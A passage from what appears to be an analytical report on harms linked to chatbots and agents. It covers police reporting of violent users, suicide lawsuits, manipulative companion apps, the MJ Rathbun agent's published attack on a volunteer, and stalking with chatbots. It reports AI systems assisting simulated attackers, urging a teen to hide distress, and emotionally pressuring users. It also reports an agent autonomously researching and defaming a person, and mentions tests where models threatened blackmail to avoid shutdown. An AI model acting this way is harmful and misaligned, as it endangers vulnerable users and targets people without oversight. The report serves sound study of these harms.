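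After the shooting, the company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated tools are. It said ChatGPT would direct distressed users to helplines in their own region.

### The case for a lower threshold

The main argument for reporting more users is that a missed report may lead to several deaths, while a mistaken one may bring an innocent person an unpleasant visit from the police. The oracore.dev article argues that companies should report credible signs of violence without waiting for an imminent threat.

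Other companies already report threats to police. Meta said it contacted police around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. That shows large-scale reporting is practical, but not how many of the threats were real.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes a duty to report users to police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), he argues that it would push companies to watch their users more closely, and that low standards for reporting could expose innocent people to police investigations "or worse". He also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots. Technology companies also handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents, so the same reasoning could cover nearly everything people write.

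Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because the thoughts frighten them, and they may stop telling anyone if they expect a visit from the police. Reporting users could therefore do more harm than good if the chatbot would have directed them to help, though the effect depends on how well the chatbot responds.

### Why even a good classifier flags mostly innocent people

Attackers are so rare that even a small error rate among other users produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a year and 100 of them are planning an attack. If a classifier flags 90 of the attackers and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, it produces about 100,000 false alarms.

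A thousandth of 100 million is 100,000, so the chance that a flagged user is an attacker is:

90 ÷ (90 + 100,000) ≈ 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100

Human reviewers then decide whom to report. Suppose they report 60 of the 90 flagged attackers and 1% of the flagged innocent users under a strict threshold, and 81 of those attackers and 5% of those innocent users under a lower one.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
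|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported | 60 | 81 |
| Innocent users reported | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of reports that concern an attacker | 5.7% | 1.6% |

The lower threshold finds 21 more attackers and reports 4,000 more innocent people, about 190 for each extra attacker. These figures are invented, and real ones could be much better or worse.

Whether 190 mistaken reports are too many depends on what the police do with them. Many people would accept that many mistaken phone calls or visits from a mental health worker to stop a mass shooting, but if the police sent armed officers each time, some of the mistakes could be fatal. The police would also have nearly five times as many reports and might give each one less attention. The extra 21 attackers are therefore a best case, because the police may not prevent an attack even when the attacker has been reported.

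The example is a weaker objection to reporting Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI's staff had already read her messages and thought them serious enough to close her account. Users banned after that kind of review are a much smaller group than everyone a classifier flags, and presumably a more dangerous one. Banning a user without reporting them also tells the user that the company has noticed, while leaving everyone else unaware. After her ban, Van Rootselaar opened another account.

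Geist accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban alone. Instead of lowering the threshold, he would make companies publish their criteria and, every year, the total number of users they report. Governments could then write common standards if the companies' own were too strict. Those totals would supply some of the numbers missing from the table, but they would be more useful if the police also disclosed how many reports involved a real threat.

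### How chatbots answer users who voice violent plans

Companies can report dangerous users they notice, but a simpler safeguard is for the chatbot to refuse to help them. In December 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with the broadcaster CNN to test whether ten chatbots would refuse. CCDH published the results as *Killer Apps* in 2026.

The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. Their scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings. In each scenario, they sent two messages suggesting an interest in violence and then made two practical requests. The test produced 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*.

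| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% |
| ChatGPT | Assisted in 61% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | Assisted in more than half |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in 68% |

On average, the chatbots assisted in about three-quarters of cases and discouraged violence in 12%. DeepSeek ended one reply about rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Character.AI, playing a cartoon character, encouraged violence in seven cases.

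With 72 responses per chatbot, percentages near the middle of the scale have a margin of error of about 11 points. The gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Perplexity and Meta AI could be.

Claude did best because it connected requests to earlier ones. When a tester asked where to buy knives, it refused and listed the concerning questions that had come before. Kaun (2026), who presented the findings for CCDH, takes this as proof that effective safeguards are technically possible. But Claude failed to refuse in 23 of 72 responses. It discouraged the user in 76% of responses, more often than it refused, so some replies must have combined a warning with at least part of an answer.

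Gizmodo calls Snapchat's My AI a wrapper around ChatGPT, meaning that Snapchat runs OpenAI's model inside its own product, yet My AI refused more often than ChatGPT did. Snapchat's instructions or filters may explain the difference, or My AI may have been using a different version of the model.

OpenAI called the test methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to refuse more reliably. Google said the researchers had tested an older version of Gemini, which had answered some of the prompts appropriately. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Character.AI pointed to the disclaimers in its product. All these tests are a year old, so they are weak evidence about current models.

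Many of the test's requests were for things that are easy to find, such as a map of a school, and would have been harmless from another user. The test therefore measured only whether a chatbot took account of the conversation, not whether its answer made an attack more likely to succeed. The conversations were also only four messages long. In *DelusionEval*, which uses excerpts from much longer real conversations, GPT-5.4 encouraged or helped with violence less often than either Claude model, so a model that does well on one kind of test may not do well on the other.

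Some attackers have asked chatbots for practical help. Matthew Livelsberger sought guidance from ChatGPT before he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, and investigators recovered the logs. In Finland that May, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school after allegedly spending months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. Livelsberger might have found similar material with a search engine. The chatbot's role is harder to dismiss in the Finnish case, because a search engine does not help someone revise a manifesto for months. An early refusal might have made the boy reconsider, or he might have carried on writing alone.

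## Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine: suicides after months of chatbot conversation

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion app. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after seven months of regular conversation with ChatGPT. In similar lawsuits, their parents claim that the boys came to depend on a chatbot, that it drew them away from other people, and that it kept talking when it should have got them help.

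Suicide rarely has a single cause, so the most anyone could show is that a chatbot added to an existing risk. People in the United States who are thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour. In the UK and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create characters or talk to ones made by other users. Setzer started using it in April 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. His main companion was a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents his parents, says the conversations became romantic and sexual role play, and that at least once a character urged him to stay "loyal" by avoiding "other women".

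Setzer told the character that he was having suicidal thoughts. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that it asked him about them and later brought them up again on its own, and that no effective safeguard interrupted the conversation. She also alleges that when he expressed doubts about his plan, it told him they were no reason to hold back. But in other messages, which the New York Times published in October 2024, the character told him not to talk like that and said it would not let him hurt himself.

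In their last exchange, Setzer told the character he would come home to it, and it asked him to do so. He died moments later. The reply is what a character in the story would say to an absent lover, and it doesn't show that the model had linked his message to suicide. A person who remembered his earlier messages would probably have been alarmed. A chatbot playing a role needs a way to drop the role when the user may be in danger, and according to his family, this one had none that worked.

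Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Character.AI expressed condolences but denied responsibility. It told CBS News that Setzer had edited some of the character's replies and had written the most explicit ones himself, which, if true, makes the logs harder to interpret. It also argued that free speech rights protected its chatbots' output, but a judge let most of the case go ahead.

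In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so no jury will decide how much the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had already been struggling with his mental health. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists Garcia's case among several likely to end in a settlement.

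### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Raine first used ChatGPT for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents' complaint. By November 2024 he was also discussing music and jiu-jitsu with it. Later that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. In December he told it that he sometimes found the idea of suicide calming. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.

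Adam Raine's parents allege that over the following months ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding details of crisis services. When he described earlier attempts, it suggested medical attention but continued the conversation. In this report's terms, they accuse it of both assistance and reinforcement.

The complaint also says that after he had a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it there. It offered to help him work out whom he could safely talk to, but added that they could also keep it between themselves.

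If the quotations are fair, this is the most serious exchange in the complaint that does not involve practical help. Raine was saying he wanted someone to intervene, and the chatbot advised against the step that might have led someone to do so.

The complaint says OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Even if many were false alarms, such a large rise in one account is a much clearer warning than any single message.

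The complaint also says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did. This figure is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT writes much longer messages than most users and a referral to a suicide helpline may count as a mention.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI said in November 2025 that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described significant risk factors going back several years, including recurring suicidal thoughts (Insurance Journal, 2025). He had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

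These claims are compatible with the family's. If both sides have counted correctly, ChatGPT referred him to help about once for every two of his own 213 mentions of suicide. It could still have advised him, in another message, not to confide in his mother.

The parents' own complaint supports OpenAI's point that Raine was already at risk. It quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so ChatGPT did not give him the idea. ChatGPT may still have made the danger worse, and a history of suicidal thoughts is a reason to take more care with someone.

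In its filing, OpenAI also blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death*. Whatever its legal merits, the claim of unforeseeable use is hard to accept. OpenAI had clearly foreseen that distressed teenagers would use ChatGPT, because it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to users who talked about self-harm and had added extra protections for users it knew were under 18.

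### Christian Faith Madison's religious delusions

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for emails and expenses. She died by suicide in June 2025, and her family sued OpenAI in California a year later. They allege that GPT-4o fed her grandiose religious delusions and so encouraged her death. Dupré's headline about the lawsuit quotes the words "You are not delusional... You are prophetic". OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment.

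According to OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026), the family makes much the same broader argument as the Raines, that the product's design put engagement ahead of safety. But the danger the family describes is different. Raine told ChatGPT explicitly that he was thinking about suicide, and a filter can look for such statements. Someone who believes she has a divine mission may sound elated rather than desperate, and may not think of what she is planning as suicide, so a helpline number would mean little to her. The chatbot would have to question the belief itself, which GPT-4o often failed to do in the tests by Moore and colleagues described earlier.

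As with Soelberg, the public has seen only fragments of the conversations. It is unclear when Madison's delusions began, or whether ChatGPT ever challenged them.

A lawsuit from October 2026 makes a stronger claim than any of these. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, 15-year-old Mathias Habib died after three months of conversations in which ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into bleak philosophy. The group says he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If the full logs confirm this account, it would be a case of instigation. But teenagers often hide distress from their families, so the lack of another known cause is weak evidence that the chatbot was the only cause.

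### Dependence and isolation

The lawsuits describe dependence as developing gradually. ChatGPT was always available, remembered what Raine had told it and answered sympathetically, so he brought it more of his problems. His parents blame features including a memory that was on by default and language that implied ChatGPT had feelings. They say he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

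The claim that a chatbot isolated someone is separate from the claim that he relied on it, since a person can rely heavily on a chatbot and still see friends. When Raine said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the side of him he chose to show, whereas it had seen everything. This reply compared the chatbot favourably with someone who loved him. The chatbot character Setzer talked to did something similar when it asked him to be loyal.

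As in Soelberg's case, it is hard to tell whether long hours with a chatbot deepened the boys' isolation or only took up time they would have spent alone anyway. The messages are better evidence than the hours, because they show whether the chatbot encouraged a boy to withdraw from other people.

### Emotional pressure when users say goodbye

Some companion apps pressure users to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the app's chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each was emotionally manipulative.

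When users tried to leave, PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative in 59% of cases, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a wellness service, gave no manipulative replies in 200 cases.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Chatbots also claimed to be hurt, demanded an answer or hinted that they had something more to tell the user. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot role-played holding the user back or implied that the user needed its permission to leave.

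De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
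|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Said it needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complained that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Role-played grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hinted at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. People stayed because the hint made them curious, or in some cases because another reply made them angry enough to argue, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative farewell, and in three-quarters the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, as they would with a human.

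Guilt had no measurable effect, but the participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A teenager who has talked to the same character for months might feel much guiltier about leaving it. The experiment did not test this or measure any effect on mental health. It also can't show that the companies designed the replies to keep people online. A model playing a devoted partner might produce them because such characters talk that way in fiction.

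The study is good evidence of process harm, in the sense used earlier. A mild example is "You're leaving already?", which friends also say to each other. It is harder to excuse a chatbot telling a lonely person that it exists only for them.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. The company explained that ChatGPT might give a helpline number when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that broke its rules. OpenAI also said that its filters sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through replies they should have blocked.

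This admission was general, and OpenAI did not say that it explained Raine's death. But it makes the family's account more believable, because a chatbot that failed in this way would produce both the 100 referrals and the harmful replies. Later tests by Moore and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-5.4.

The people most at risk are therefore likely to get the least reliable protection, since someone who confides in a chatbot for hours every night has much longer conversations than someone who asks it for a recipe. Starting a new chat does not solve the problem, because the model may then lack the earlier messages that would show that an innocent-looking question is alarming.

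### What OpenAI changed

Within a week or so of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced parental controls and said it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*). By October 2025 it was also building a system to predict whether a user was under 18 (OpenAI, 2025). Parental controls work only if parents know their child uses ChatGPT and set the controls up. Parents whose son seemed to be using it for homework might not have thought this was urgent.

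Changes to the model itself reach more people. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, and replies that fostered emotional reliance by about 80%. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 77% to 91%, which cut failures by about three-fifths. The company also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

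Mental health clinicians judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. Their judgment is more convincing than an automated score, but OpenAI recruited them, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

In May 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the latest updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company did not give the starting rate. The improvement could be, for example, a rise from 60% to 90%, or one from 20% to 30% that still left most replies unsafe.

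Outside tests give some support to OpenAI's claim of progress. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm more than twice as often as GPT-4o. All of these results concern what the chatbot writes. OpenAI has not published evidence that fewer users harmed themselves after the changes. Such evidence would be difficult to obtain because the company rarely learns what happens to a user after a conversation ends.

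### Character.AI's limits on minors and its bankruptcy

In October 2025, Character.AI announced the more drastic step of barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The restriction took effect that November, and the company said it would introduce new age checks to enforce it.

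Character.AI's age limit addresses the alleged danger more directly than improving the chatbot's replies would, provided the company can tell who is under 18. Kentucky's Attorney General, who is suing Character.AI, says that the limit was not a complete ban and that the service lacks effective age verification. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Bloomberg Law that the change left the incentives behind the product's design intact and that adults were susceptible too (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). There is no public evidence yet on whether the limit reduced harm. Some teenagers may have moved to other apps, and a few may have lost a source of comfort.

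On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy so that it could sell its business under court supervision. It cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, so the collapse cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

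On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the app, its brand and its AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to upholding the platform's safety standards. The limit on teenagers began as a company policy, so a new owner could relax it wherever no law or court order requires it.

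### People who say a chatbot helped them

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) said the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide.

The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died or given up on the app. As with the lawsuits, nobody can observe what would have happened in these 30 cases without the chatbot. Dismissing these accounts for that reason while accepting the families' claims would be inconsistent. Both are plausible, and they may have the same explanation. People can talk to a chatbot at three in the morning without being judged, which can calm one person but keep another from calling a friend.

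The evidence on milder problems is firmer. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the manipulative farewells, had earlier found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6 points on a 27-point scale among depressed people who used it, compared with fewer than 3 among those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who know they are getting treatment often feel better for that reason alone.

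The trial measured symptoms and was far too small to detect an effect on suicide. Therabot also differed from the products in the lawsuits. Its developers trained it on therapeutic conversations written for that purpose, and staff monitored its messages to participants and could contact anyone who seemed at risk.

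## An AI agent's published attack on a software volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking the character of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Unlike the chatbot users in the earlier cases, Shambaugh had not sought a conversation with an AI system.

### From a closed request to a public attack

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free tool for drawing graphs in the programming language Python that people download about 130 million times a month. Volunteers review proposed changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Because AI tools had begun to swamp them with poor submissions, they accept new code only if a human who understands it is involved, as Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

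MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement. Shambaugh had already found it and wanted to leave it as a first exercise for a beginner, so he had spent longer describing and testing it than he would have needed to write it. He closed the agent's request and considered doing so routine. In his second post, *More Things Have Happened*, he adds that the maintainers later judged the improvement too fragile to include.

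On 11 February the agent published an article of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for grounds to accuse him of hypocrisy, and the web for personal information about him. The article claimed that he was insecure and afraid of AI replacing him, and it presented invented details as facts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded that the agent then posted a link in the GitHub discussion with the words "Judge the code, not the coder". A second article listed lessons from the dispute, including to "fight back".

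The agent later published an apology, but it left the attack online and kept offering code to other projects. The person who had set it up came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped.

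### How the agent could do this

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and keeps it working without supervision. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine with almost any model, with no central server between the user and the agent. The operator gave the agent its own accounts and a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal files. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

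Shambaugh's fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*, quotes the operator's description of the set-up. Together with the GitHub records, it suggests that the attack happened roughly like this:

1. **A reminder started a round of work.** The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to find projects, submit code and check for replies.
2. **The agent read Shambaugh's reply.** His reason for closing the request became part of the text from which the model produced its next action.
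3. **A personality file shaped the response.** OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md at the start of each session, which works much like a system prompt.
4. **The agent looked him up.** It could search GitHub and the web without asking permission.
5. **It published the article.** GitHub hosted the agent's blog, so the agent could publish there with the same tools it used to submit code.

The operator had also told the agent to blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub. That instruction explains why the agent posted about this exchange, but not why the post was a personal attack.

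The personality file offers a partial explanation. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not let humans or AI bully it. It also included instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information, and it never mentioned attacking anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

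The operator says they supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they did not read the attack before it was published, and that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional".

### Whether anyone ordered it

Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warned that nobody could tell whether the agent had acted alone or was a human pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh later estimated the odds of three explanations, using his own judgement rather than a calculation.

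| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without an order or approval | 75% | Continuous activity, AI-style writing, the operator's account |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and could have invented the account |
| A human posed as an agent or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | No earlier attack of this type, and many humans pose as agents elsewhere |

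His third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, contains the best evidence that the attacker was not a human posing as an AI agent. GitHub's records show the account working day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into that period. The agent also produced long, researched articles faster than a person could have written them.

This is much weaker evidence against an order from the operator, because sending one would have taken only a moment. Shambaugh acknowledged to Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time.

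Most of the evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack comes from the operator, who has an obvious reason to deny it. The personality file the operator released matches one on the agent's blog, apart from several missing lines at the end. But the operator could post to that blog, so the two copies are not independent. The agent wrote that its operator had given it guidance only after the attack, but in the same comment it seemed to confuse itself with the operator. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reports that the operator was deleting the virtual machine and server, which probably held the best records.

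The operator's account includes the unflattering detail that they had told the agent to stop asking them questions, which someone inventing a defence would have little reason to add. The agent also made no other attacks, which would be somewhat surprising if the operator wanted to cause trouble. But one reader of Shambaugh's blog thought the article's tone was too unlike the agent's other posts, and suspected that the operator was role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally. Shambaugh's ranking of the three explanations seems right, but the surviving evidence doesn't justify much confidence in the gap between 75% and 20%.

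Even if nobody ordered the attack, it is unclear who wrote the agent's most combative instructions. OpenClaw's standard personality file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator says they do not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. The misspelt line calling the agent a god looks like it was written by a person, while other lines look like they were written by a model.

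The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it could have picked up ideas from other agents' posts. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the network, found that Moltbook has OpenClaw agents download and follow a file of instructions every 30 minutes.

Shambaugh told Weiss that the attack was consistent with how language models work. The personality file gave the model a role, and the internet has plenty of examples of opinionated people lashing out after a rejection. This explains the article without assuming that the agent felt insulted. On this account, the operator still bears much of the responsibility, because they ran an agent with a combative persona, told it to blog and did not read what it wrote.

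### Readers, reporters and Shambaugh himself

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its article rather than to his own account. He did not count them systematically, and some of those readers may already have disliked matplotlib's policy. He thinks the article persuaded people because it was emotionally compelling and because checking a claim takes far more effort than making one. Participants in the persuasion experiments had the same difficulty with long series of factual claims.

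On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. Two days later, Ars Technica admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had fabricated them. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs, and he guesses that the tool could not read it and made up plausible quotations.

According to Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled*, the reporter said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had not checked the quotations in his notes against the blog. Ars Technica later dismissed him (Daring Fireball, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards*, 2026). Shambaugh had no editor to complain to when the agent's article appeared, but he considers the Ars Technica case an example of accountability working, because the site retracted the story, the reporter apologised and readers knew whom to blame.

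The attack seems to have done him little lasting harm. He told Weiss in March that it had not bothered him personally and that he was more enthusiastic about volunteering than before. He had called the article defamatory on his blog, but he said in the interview that he did not think it was libellous, because the false parts were not seriously damaging. The pressure also failed to get the code accepted into matplotlib.

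Shambaugh was unusually well prepared, though. He knew that an AI agent had written the article, so he did not fear a violent stranger. He had already had his personal details removed from commercial databases, and he could spend hours that day writing a public reply. Someone without that knowledge or time might have been frightened or given in. He worries that an employer's AI system could find the article and treat it as a fair description of him.

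The volunteer compares the attack to blackmail, and cites tests in which Anthropic's models threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. Public shaming is a better description, because MJ Rathbun published at once instead of threatening to publish unless he gave way.

### How this differs from older harassment bots

People have long used bots to harass others. With a simple bot, a person chooses the targets and writes the messages that the bot repeats. An agent can read years of someone's public work and write an accusation specific to them. If the operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun also chose its own target.

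Shambaugh estimates that the attack took one or two of the agent's 59 hours of activity, and he warns that one person with a hundred agents could target thousands of people. It is already plausible for one person to run many agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* reports that security researchers found about 17,000 people controlling the agents on Moltbook, an average of 88 agents each. Many of the agent accounts may have been inactive or fake, since Moltbook did not limit how many an agent could register.

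An agent does not get tired or lose interest in a quarrel, and its articles can stay online after it stops running. Finding its operator is also slow and expensive, so few people would try over one insulting article. Shambaugh told Weiss that he would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena the email provider, and might still not get a name.

### Few later cases

Few similar attacks are on record, and the closest is milder. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that an agent named Tom published several blog posts complaining about Wikipedia's editors after they banned it. The journalist Will Knight describes an experiment in which agents apparently identified the laboratory's head from the web and sent him urgent emails saying that nobody was paying attention to them. One agent talked about taking its concerns to the press.

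On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. He expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common. The deliberate cases include those where people direct AI systems at a victim, which the next section covers.

Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not realise that an AI agent is responsible. Shambaugh thinks he was lucky that MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent. If an agent posed as a human, its target would probably assume an angry stranger had written the attack.

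### Traceable operators and rules for agents

Shambaugh wants agents to identify themselves, operators to be liable for what their agents do, and platforms to enforce rules that link agents to their operators. Liability is the simplest to justify, because it stops operators from blaming the software. Techdirt reports that a US appeals court took a similar approach to hacking in August 2026, ruling that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under federal law. The ruling does not cover insults or false accusations, and liability is of little use to a victim who cannot find the operator.

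Platforms could make operators easier to find by checking who they are. Moltbook already asks a human to verify each agent by email and with a post on X, but these checks lead only to other accounts, which may be anonymous too. Checking identity documents would work better, though people planning abuse could register their agents as humans. To prevent that, a platform would have to check everyone, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous. It could keep the names secret unless a court asked for them, but a data leak would still expose them.

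Another option is to require human approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person. That might have stopped this article, but only if the operator had read it, and this operator had told the agent not to request approval. The requirement would also remove much of the appeal of software that people can leave running for days. Anyone can remove the check from free software, and no company can recall the copies of OpenClaw or of open models already on people's computers.

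One reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that projects charge agents $100 in Bitcoin for each submission. A fee would make operators more careful, but another reader wondered whether an agent might extort the money from someone.

Platforms could also require operators to keep their agents' logs for a fixed period. This would burden hobbyists, and the logs could contain other people's private information. But in this case, they might have shown whether the operator messaged the agent in the eight hours before the attack.

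## Stalking and bullying with chatbots

In the two best-documented stalking cases, a person chose the victims, whereas MJ Rathbun may have chosen its own target. James Florence, an information technology worker from Massachusetts, built chatbots that impersonated a woman he was stalking. Brett Dadig, a podcaster from Pennsylvania, said ChatGPT encouraged him during the months when he stalked 11 women. Both men pleaded guilty, but the evidence about the chatbot's role is much stronger in Florence's case.

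### James Florence's impersonation chatbots

From 2008 until 2024, Florence harassed women he knew, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. He made fake nude pictures of them, opened accounts in their names and published their contact details. He used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms.

Florence began using chatbots late in this campaign. In the *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), filed in the U.S. District Court, District of Massachusetts, he admitted creating at least three between about September 2023 and July 2024, all impersonating the same woman. He gave them her name, her picture and details of her life and job, and they held sexually explicit conversations with strangers. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real home address and invite him over.

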